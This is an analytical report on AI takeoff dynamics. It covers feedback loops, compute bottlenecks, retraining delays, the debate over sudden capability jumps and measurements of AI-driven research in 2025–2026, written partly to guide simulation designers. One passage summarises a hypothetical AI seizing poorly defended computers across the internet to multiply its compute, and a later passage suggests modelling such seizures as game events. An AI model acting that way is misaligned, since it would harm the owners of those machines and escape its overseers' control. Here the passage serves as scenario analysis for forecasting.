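Even if the software loop would fade by itself, progress can accelerate when earnings from AI are spent on more compute and data. For the case where AI companies or whole economies reinvest these earnings, Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of three loops: the software loop, one in which earnings buy training compute and data, and one in which earnings buy compute for research. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1. For example, loops with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would together cause acceleration, although each would fade by itself. The sum doesn't account for delays, so a loop that depends on new chip factories may determine whether progress eventually accelerates but have little effect in the first year.

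Their sum is a special case of a rule that Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek published in 2026. The rule uses a grid that records how strongly each growing stock, such as software, chips or data, speeds up the growth of every other. The grid's dominant eigenvalue is a single number that measures how much a gain grows on average as it circulates through all the loops. Acceleration again requires a value above 1.

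Feedback can accelerate under much weaker conditions in an entire economy than in software on fixed chips. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, starts from the fact that standard models have increasing returns, meaning that doubling technology and all the other inputs more than doubles output. This doesn't cause explosive growth today because an economy can't use its output to manufacture more workers, but it will be able to once AI can do human work.

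Suppose output is A × K, where A is now the level of technology and K is a stock of machines that includes AI workers. If the economy reinvests a fixed share of output, K grows at a rate proportional to A. Any lasting improvement in technology therefore makes growth faster, even if ideas become much harder to find and r is only 0.2. If inputs in fixed supply, such as land, account for 10% of production, r has to exceed 0.1 for growth to accelerate. The review acknowledges that growth may also depend on good institutions, which would weaken the case that a larger workforce is enough. Like the software result, this one doesn't predict when growth will accelerate, since it holds whether machines take a month or a decade to double.

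Feedback loops can also run between organisations. Suppose two laboratories each get back 0.8 of any gain in the next round of development, and each gives the other 0.3 by publishing or by losing staff to it. Alone, a gain at either laboratory would shrink to a third of its size within five rounds. Together they get back 1.1 each round, and the gain is 60% larger after five rounds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives the general condition for this kind of amplification and compares some invented cases. In these, three open laboratories, none of which could amplify its own gains alone, go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive ones take 6.1 years despite putting in 25% more effort. The particular numbers mean little because the author chose them to illustrate the mechanism. But a game that gives each laboratory its own research track,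 with no leaks between them, omits this mechanism and would therefore underestimate how much secrecy slows the whole field.

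## How far do compute and experiment time hold the loop back?

A software-only takeoff would lack the growth in computing power behind the historical estimates of r. The strongest objection to the idea is that this would limit experiments. Researchers usually have to test a new algorithm to learn whether it works, and tests need compute. Automating research gives a company many more researchers but no more chips. It may even leave fewer chips for experiments, because the AI researchers need chips to run.

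Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments, meaning training that did not feed directly into a public product, and 10% on final training runs. If researchers already have to wait for compute, having a thousand times as many researchers might mostly make the wait longer.

### Ceilings on research speed

How much the extra researchers help depends on substitutability, which is how far more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express it with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function. With compute and labour both measured relative to their starting amounts, the formula is:

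research effort = [w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, and w is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other. Jones's formula for a research team is a version of this one, in which the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest, as compute does here.

If ρ is above zero, enough labour can replace any amount of compute. If ρ is below zero, the two inputs are complements, and a company's compute limits its pace however many researchers it has. With equal weights and C fixed at 1, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows without limit, which leaves a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.5 this is 2², so research can go at most 4 times faster. For ρ = −0.2 it is 2⁵, or 32 times faster.

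Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), instead. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so the dividing line is at σ = 1.

| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 10 times the labour | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.6 | 96 | None |

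Full automation might well multiply research labour a thousandfold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. This assumes that expert-level AI needs about as much compute to run as today's systems. The top and bottom rows of the table differ almost fiftyfold with a thousand times the labour but only twofold with ten times, so ordinary growth in research staff gives little evidence about which row is right.

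The ceilings also depend on the weight given to each input. If a company divides its budget efficiently, each weight equals that input's share of research spending at the start. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. Putting two-thirds of the weight on compute lowers the ceilings from 4 to 2.3 and from 32 to 7.6.

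A ceiling also stops progress from compounding. Once research effort is close to it, better AI adds almost nothing, while new ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that when compute and labour are complements, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find, in which case a fixed team of humans could have started one. When ρ is zero, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight, which is 2 if the weights are equal. Of the nine central estimates in the last section's table, only the one for logic-puzzle solvers is that high. When ρ is above zero, the condition is the familiar r > 1. A designer who adds AI researchers to a team's research points regardless of its chips in effect assumes ρ = 1, far beyond the bottom of the table.

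### Two answers from one dataset

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies spend money. Between 2014 and 2024, chips became much cheaper relative to staff. The two inputs look like substitutes if a company responds to a 1% fall in the relative price of compute by raising its compute per employee by more than 1%, and like complements if the increase is less than 1%. The dataset has 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and combines headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute.

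With raw compute as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour can easily substitute for compute. A second estimate replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour can't make up for missing experiments at all.

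The two versions give opposite answers because they price compute differently. One uses the price of a unit of raw compute, which fell relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if compute were replacing labour. The other uses the price of a full-size experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest training runs grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, as they would if labour couldn't easily replace them.

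Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, though the two definitions differ. Because Whitfill and Wu's ratio is fixed, the number of full-size experiments never changes in their data, so the second estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed.

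The fixed ratio also weakens one of their arguments against their first version. They reason that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the result. But research compute here is training compute divided by three, so adding training compute was almost bound to change the result.

Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. This is true of the second version, where σ never rises above 0.13, but the first version is less stable. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers its σ to 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which is below the dividing line. At equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times.

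No better estimate had appeared by September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, list only the 2025 study and call its findings inconclusive. The effect is hard to estimate partly because both inputs have grown together. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so there are few cases in which one was plentiful and the other scarce. The randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose would create such cases.

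### Getting more from the same chips

Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r to allow for a fixed stock of chips, but they think AI researchers could get much more out of the chips they have.

One way around limited compute is to run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. If AI researchers could do this routinely, they might skip large experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for this saving, but they point out that a fixed saving makes no difference to whether progress explodes. A company that can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size gets a thousand times as many useful experiments. That number then stays the same while its AI workforce keeps growing, so extrapolation has to keep improving to remove the bottleneck.

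Predicting how a known design will perform is also easier than discovering which new design will work best at full size. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute and relatively small ones when it uses little, so a small test would have understated its value. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and 1.5-fold at small ones. Eth and Davidson raise the related worry that each increase in scale used to open up untried algorithms, and that this supply would end if the stock of chips were fixed. They suggest that research could shift to work that needs little compute, such as prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, which is already possible, or even to a kind of AI that needs no training, which is speculation.

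Another way is to choose experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well 20 AI models design experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran all the code. The eight tasks included selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The top model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, got as much from its compute as the best human expert on each task would have got from 2.3 times as much (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

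In the production function, better choice of experiments works like extra compute, so a multiplier of 2.3 would raise a ceiling of 4 to about 9. As with extrapolation, a one-off gain would not remove the ceiling. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. If the faster pace continued during a takeoff, the effective supply of experiments would grow quickly even with a fixed number of chips. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would make experimental compute go about 15% further, roughly the gain per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration according to Cunningham and colleagues. But this applies only to research spending on AI-directed experiments. If a third of spending still went to human researchers and experiments took more than about 30%, the loop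 would not sustain itself.

The tasks may also make the models look more capable than they are, because each has a fast and reliable score, which research at leading companies often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

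One of their side experiments comes close to directly testing whether thinking can replace experiments. They made Opus 5.0, an earlier model, keep thinking while its experiments ran, until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the experiment had finished. It then got 1.38 times as much out of its compute, at a 53% higher total cost. More thinking may therefore replace some experiments, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

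Eth and Davidson's remaining argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose an advance cuts the compute needed to train a given model to a tenth. A company that tests its ideas on models of a fixed ability can now run ten times as many tests with the same compute. If the numbers of experiments and AI researchers both grow in proportion to software efficiency, research effort does too, and the condition for acceleration is r > 1 whatever the value of ρ.

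But the company will probably also use the advance to train a better leading model on the same chips. If new ideas need testing at, say, a tenth of the size of that model's training run, each test takes as many chip-hours as before, so the company can't run more of them. Whitfill and Wu, like Chan and colleagues, conclude that efficiency gains can't remove the bottleneck by themselves if experiments have to grow with the leading models. The company could instead use the whole gain to run each test with fewer chip-hours, but then its leading model would get no better. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way, and they call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

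### Waiting for the next model

Training a leading model takes months, which would limit progress even if chips for experiments were plentiful. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow it.

Eth and Davidson imagine a company whose training runs last two months, until better algorithms make training 30 times more efficient. The company cuts the next run to a third of the time and uses the remaining tenfold gain to train a bigger system. If every new model found another 30-fold improvement, the runs would last 60 days, 20 days, about a week and so on, for a total of 90 days. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

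The length of the delay depends on the size of each step. Suppose each new model finds only a doubling in efficiency, and the company splits that gain in the same proportion. Each run is then about a fifth shorter than the last. Making software 1,000 times more efficient takes ten runs and about 270 days of training, whereas two runs and 80 days get almost as far in the 30-fold case. Eth and Davidson add that the length of a run is partly a choice. A company whose model will soon be out of date has good reason to train a smaller one and finish earlier.

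Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow such an explosion. Its theoretical analysis finds that if progress would accelerate without retraining, it still accelerates with it. In its spreadsheet model, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Except with very extreme inputs, the explosion lasts more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second. A takeoff that a simple equation puts at four months could therefore take about a year, which might double or triple the number of turns in a game.

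These results rely on training runs getting shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens if they can't keep getting shorter. Ord calls the time each round of the feedback loop takes the generation time, and shows that capability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, however large the gain from each round. The equations in the last section leave out generation time because they treat every improvement as feeding back immediately.

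Suppose the first round takes three months, each later round takes half as long as the one before, and each doubles capability. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into six months. But if training, testing and safety checks always take at least a month, the third round and all later ones last a month each, and capability doubles every month from then on. That is still extremely fast, but the doublings no longer speed up. Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end at about this point, although growth could still accelerate for a while if each round brought a larger gain than the last. A game that allows one new generation of AI per three-month turn also sets a minimum round length.

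## Would capability jump or climb steadily?

The equations so far all produce smooth curves, so even the most explosive one takes capability through every level on the way up. An older debate was about whether AI might instead improve slowly for years and then leap ahead almost at once. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a long series of alternating essays in 2008, with Yudkowsky expecting the leap. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side ten years later.

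### A threshold for self-improvement

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to explain how small changes can have a sudden effect. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. Each pull raised k, and the neutron count climbed and then settled at a higher level. When k reached 1.0006, the count stopped settling and doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 from the other neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, so a change of less than 1% in k would have made growth 1,200 times faster.

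For AI, k would be how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Gains that have to wait for new chip factories are like the delayed neutrons, while gains from rewriting software, or from renting or stealing computers, feed back almost immediately. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI either to stall without outside help or to start improving very fast, with few cases in between.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argues that technology has grown roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same. Once the minds doing the research also improve, growth would stay at a pace people can follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. A commenter objected that someone who admits he can't calculate the course of a takeoff can't rule out one that lasts six months. Yudkowsky replied that one can judge how small a target is without knowing the path of what might hit it,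 as with the Earth and an asteroid. This is a fair answer for a long run of doublings, but the target is much bigger over a short run, because the first few doublings can happen within a year whether progress later explodes or fades.

A threshold doesn't produce a jump by itself, either. If every improvement leads to k further ones and k is below 1, each improvement made by human researchers eventually yields a total of 1 ÷ (1 − k) improvements, including itself. That is 2 when k is 0.5, 5 when k is 0.8 and 20 when k is 0.95. If k rose gradually, developers would see research speed up well before the threshold, just as Fermi saw his neutron counts rise. They would get much less warning if k went from 0.5 to 1.2 in one step. Much of the debate is about whether anything could raise k that far at once.

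### What could cause a large step?

Yudkowsky's best-known candidate for a jump in capability comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have broadly similar brains, yet only humans build rockets. *Hard Takeoff* takes this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, where a few last changes turn a mediocre mind into a powerful one. Yudkowsky called it only a light suggestion. The two lineages separated long enough ago for many adaptations to accumulate, and evolution can't build a mind that is useless until its last part is in place, because every ancestor had to survive.

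In his 2013 version, he argues instead that improving a brain apparently didn't become drastically harder, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brains also grew, even though the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought almost no benefit, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient. This is decent evidence against severely diminishing returns in evolution, though engineers may face a different curve. Good returns would make capability climb steeply, but they don't imply a jump.

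According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that let humans develop technology, so large gains were easy to make once selection began to favour those abilities. AI developers try to make their systems useful from the start, so they should make such gains gradually. This argument depends on developers having trained for the right abilities. If they had trained AI mainly to predict text or pass tests, a switch to training it for research could produce a similar jump.

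Finding a missing insight could also cause a jump. *Hard Takeoff* predicts a break when an AI understands AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite both the standard textbook and its own code. *Why AI may not foom* objects that software gains soon run out, since a program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. That limits how much tuning can improve a given method, but a new method can do far better. Sorting a million items by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, whereas a good algorithm needs about 20 million. Such a gain comes once, however, and it would start a takeoff only if it made the AI much better at finding the next one.

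Spare hardware could have the same effect. *Hard Takeoff* describes a hypothetical AI whose planned self-improvements would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents others, and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if that makes it only ten times faster, the improvements take five years, and every later one runs on all the new machines. The argument requires a large stock of suitable, idle computers. Leading AI companies already compete for chips and queue for experiments, so few may be idle. But an insight that cut the computing power needed to run AI a thousandfold would turn a company's own chips into spare hardware.

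Bostrom's *Superintelligence* fits all these possibilities into one ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that people and the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. If optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, which corresponds to r = 1 in the Jones equation. Extra hardware can suddenly raise optimisation power, and discovering a missing insight can suddenly lower recalcitrance. Bostrom thought that if a single insight had held AI back, its discovery might take a system from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

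The ratio is useful for sorting arguments but predicts little without an assumption about how recalcitrance changes. Nobody can measure recalcitrance separately from progress, so one can explain any history afterward by choosing a suitable value. The Jones equation, by contrast, assumes a particular pattern of rising difficulty, which data can contradict.

### A slightly worse version first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. An AI that makes research ten times faster should therefore follow one that makes it five times faster, which should follow one that makes it 50% faster. He also thinks the slightly worse version would bring almost as much growth and military power. On this view, the world changes radically before the most powerful systems arrive, so a "slow" takeoff means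 more upheaval early on than a fast one.

The argument assumes that a slightly worse system is nearly as useful and that someone wants it enough to build it promptly. But usefulness can fall much faster than quality. AI that works 100 times faster than people would speed up research about 50-fold if it could do 99% of the work and people did the rest, but only about ninefold if it could do 90%. The weaker system still comes first, but the argument doesn't establish how much earlier. If AI went from doing 90% of the work to 99% in two months inside one company, outsiders might well see a jump.

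Hanson bases his case for gradual change on how innovation usually works. He expects AI to improve through many small innovations, made by many firms that sell to and copy each other. Software could become a thousand times better through 1,000 improvements of 0.7% each, in which case a firm that misses ten of them is about 7% behind. It could also get there through ten doublings, in which case a firm that misses one has software half as good as its rivals'. Hanson's conclusion depends on the first pattern, and on improvements spreading faster than any one firm can make new ones. If AI researchers inside one company found hundreds of small improvements a week and kept them secret, progress would still be smooth, but other firms would not share in it.

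As Yudkowsky summarizes this view, no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. He answers that past growth came from people who couldn't enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, and that an AI could do the equivalent of both. He also doubts that greater numbers make up for lower quality. His examples are that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human and that the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team billed as "The World".

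Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of scanned human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers his position less relevant now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning. But the point about small innovations doesn't depend on scanning. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson still expected rapid change, with the world economy doubling in somewhere between a month and a year.

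### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends from about 21 areas. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity has been rising by two a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

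Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to more than a hundred. In 12 trends, or 32%, a jump of more than a hundred years also clearly broke from the earlier pattern. Ten events caused these clear breaks, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and an Egyptian pyramid. The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general.

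Some of the causes bear directly on Christiano's argument. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aircraft broke the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ocean liners. Aircraft then improved for 16 years before one had the range to cross without stopping, in 1919, and that one was about four times as fast as the best liner. Slightly worse aircraft already existed, but they were useless for crossing the Atlantic. Anyone tracking both range and speed could have predicted the jump.

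Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power per unit of weight, but it is unclear whether they improved explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a short message, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. A broad measure of research ability may therefore rise more smoothly than the score on any one test.

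AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition. This is weaker evidence for gradual progress than it looks, because smaller jumps wouldn't have counted. Software efficiency has recently tripled about every year. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be a 59,000-fold gain, but even a two-year jump would be a ninefold gain, enough to transform a race between laboratories.

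Large, clear jumps occurred in about 0.1% of the years in an average trend but accounted for about 14% of its total progress. The second figure is probably the better guide to a takeoff, because a takeoff fits much progress into few years. Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those, at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden gain is often the start of faster progress.

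### Capability and adoption

AI capabilities could jump without people's lives changing as suddenly. Sarma and colleagues cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that adoption will be slow. Factories and robots take time to build, regulators and workers may resist, and firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new tool, so productivity can even dip at first. Someone who accepts this can expect very capable AI within a few years but no fundamental change in the economy until the 2040s or later.

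AI research doesn't have to wait for other industries to adopt AI. An AI company can use a new model on its own research the day it finishes training, without finding a customer or getting a hospital to change its procedures, so slow adoption would barely affect the software loop at first. It would matter more over several years, because companies need revenue or investors' confidence to buy more chips, and both depend partly on whether anyone else finds AI useful. Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument against sudden economic change but a weak one against a takeoff of a few months inside a laboratory.

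MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting mismatch "asymmetric acceleration". Research that relies on reasoning or simulation speeds up most, drug trials speed up less, and people and institutions hardly speed up at all. They give the example of the American drug regulator, which must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. If research went ten times faster, five months of progress at the old pace would happen during a 15-day notice period.

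### Writing the shape into a simulation

A designer can represent Yudkowsky's view by giving each laboratory a hidden value of k and including a few events, such as an insight or a seizure of computers, that raise it sharply. Players shouldn't be able to predict exactly when these events will happen, though they might fund research that narrows down the timing. If Grace's pattern is right, each event should raise both current capability and the rate of progress on later turns.

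A designer who accepts Christiano's view should make capability rise smoothly, with usable systems at every level. A team would have to spend time with AI that doubles its research speed before it got AI that multiplies it by ten, and even the weaker system should give it real economic and military power. If the designer also accepts Hanson's argument, part of each team's gains should pass to its rivals on the next turn. A smooth curve can still surprise players if a team climbs several levels in one turn, so turns have to be short enough for players to see the intermediate systems.

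To represent slow adoption, a game needs one timescale for research and a slower one for society's response. Research might advance every month of game time, while a law takes six months to pass and employers hand over at most 5% of their work to AI each year. A laboratory's revenue should depend on adoption, so that slow adoption eventually limits how many chips the laboratory can buy. If research runs at ten times its old speed, a law that a government starts drafting when a new system appears will take effect after five years' worth of progress at the old speed.

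## What have measurements in 2025 and 2026 shown?

Designers of a simulation that starts in the present need estimates of how fast AI research is going and how much of that speed comes from AI. Companies have begun to publish figures on both, but the figures differ widely depending on what is counted. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude wrote over 80% of its code, that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that its researchers felt about four times as productive. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. These figures are compatible because they measure different things, namely how much of the code Claude writes, how much work people get done, and how quickly the models improve. Only METR's estimate comes close to showing whether a takeoff has begun, and it can't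 distinguish a one-off gain from a compounding one.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the 80% figure for May 2026. The share of code written by AI was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company first released its coding tool Claude Code. But this share measures only who wrote the code. An engineer still decides what to build and reviews the result, and writing code is only part of research.

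In September, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which grades research work on a scale from 0 to 5 devised by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI plays no part at level 0 and does large parts of a task under close human direction at level 3. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without anyone's involvement.

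Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Despite this steep rise, the work Claude leads can account for only a limited speed-up. If that work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger speed-up has to come partly from work that people and AI do together.

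Claude's share of the work can also grow without research going any faster, because people do more of whatever becomes easier. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes raised Claude's share but didn't save four years of anyone's time.

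Anthropic also made the measurements itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that letting AI evaluate AI's work carries risks. Other companies can't yet be compared with Anthropic. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions that OpenAI published its own update on automating research in early September. OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it. This claim describes what the system can do rather than how much of OpenAI's research it does, and OpenAI also relied on its own measurements.

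In a takeoff, the share of work at level 5 would rise from zero towards 100%. Once it reached 100%, it could not show whether progress then accelerated sharply or faded.

### How much faster research goes

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, compared with having no AI. The estimates covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat lower.

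People are poor judges of how much AI helps them work faster. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust polls that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

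METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It criticised the sample size and the questions' framing and lack of detail, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

Other self-reports are lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic judged in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

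The figures of four and less than two differ partly because they measure different things. The poll asked about one person's output, while the risk report concerned research as a whole, including steps AI hasn't sped up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one such step, human review, which has become the bottleneck because Claude now produces code faster than people can check it. In response, Anthropic now has another Claude read every proposed change first, which may move the bottleneck elsewhere.

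A progress multiplier a little below two is much smaller than a takeoff would produce. The sign of a takeoff would be a multiplier that kept rising as each new model came into use, by enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research.

### Which parts of research AI does well

AI does best at improving something that a computer can score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already removed the most obvious waste from the code that trains its leading models, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic could train those models 52 times as fast.

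A second experiment gave AI more freedom. Anthropic asked Claude-powered agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably. It measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

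Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic searched records of its researchers' work for moments when someone had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point, asked them for the next step, and had another Claude, which was told the outcome, compare their answer with the person's. Across 129 cases, the grader rated the answer from the best model of November 2025 above the person's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, so these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The rise between models is more informative because every model faced the same cases, but it depends on Claude grading other Claude models' answers fairly.

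Cunningham and colleagues report mixed results elsewhere. In recent company tests, models generally beat people who had eight to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but the models solved few of the complex debugging problems. One outside study of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

Anthropic argues that poor judgment may not hold AI back much. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only chose directions and Claude did the rest, each person could direct far more work. This is a good argument for a large speed-up, but it doesn't support Anthropic's claim of "compounding acceleration", because the people choosing directions would still limit how fast the work could go.

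### Whether models improve faster

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to look at what companies produce instead of how they do research. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic gives the examples of Claude Opus 3, which managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6, which managed 12 hours a year after that. The horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reports that he and Eli Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, one of several reasons they now expect AI to automate coding sooner.

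A takeoff would shorten the doubling time, but AI is unlikely to have caused most of this change. Kokotajlo traces the faster trend back to 2024, before Claude Code existed and when AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. In Anthropic's three examples, the horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. That shows no further acceleration, though three models are too few to establish a slowdown.

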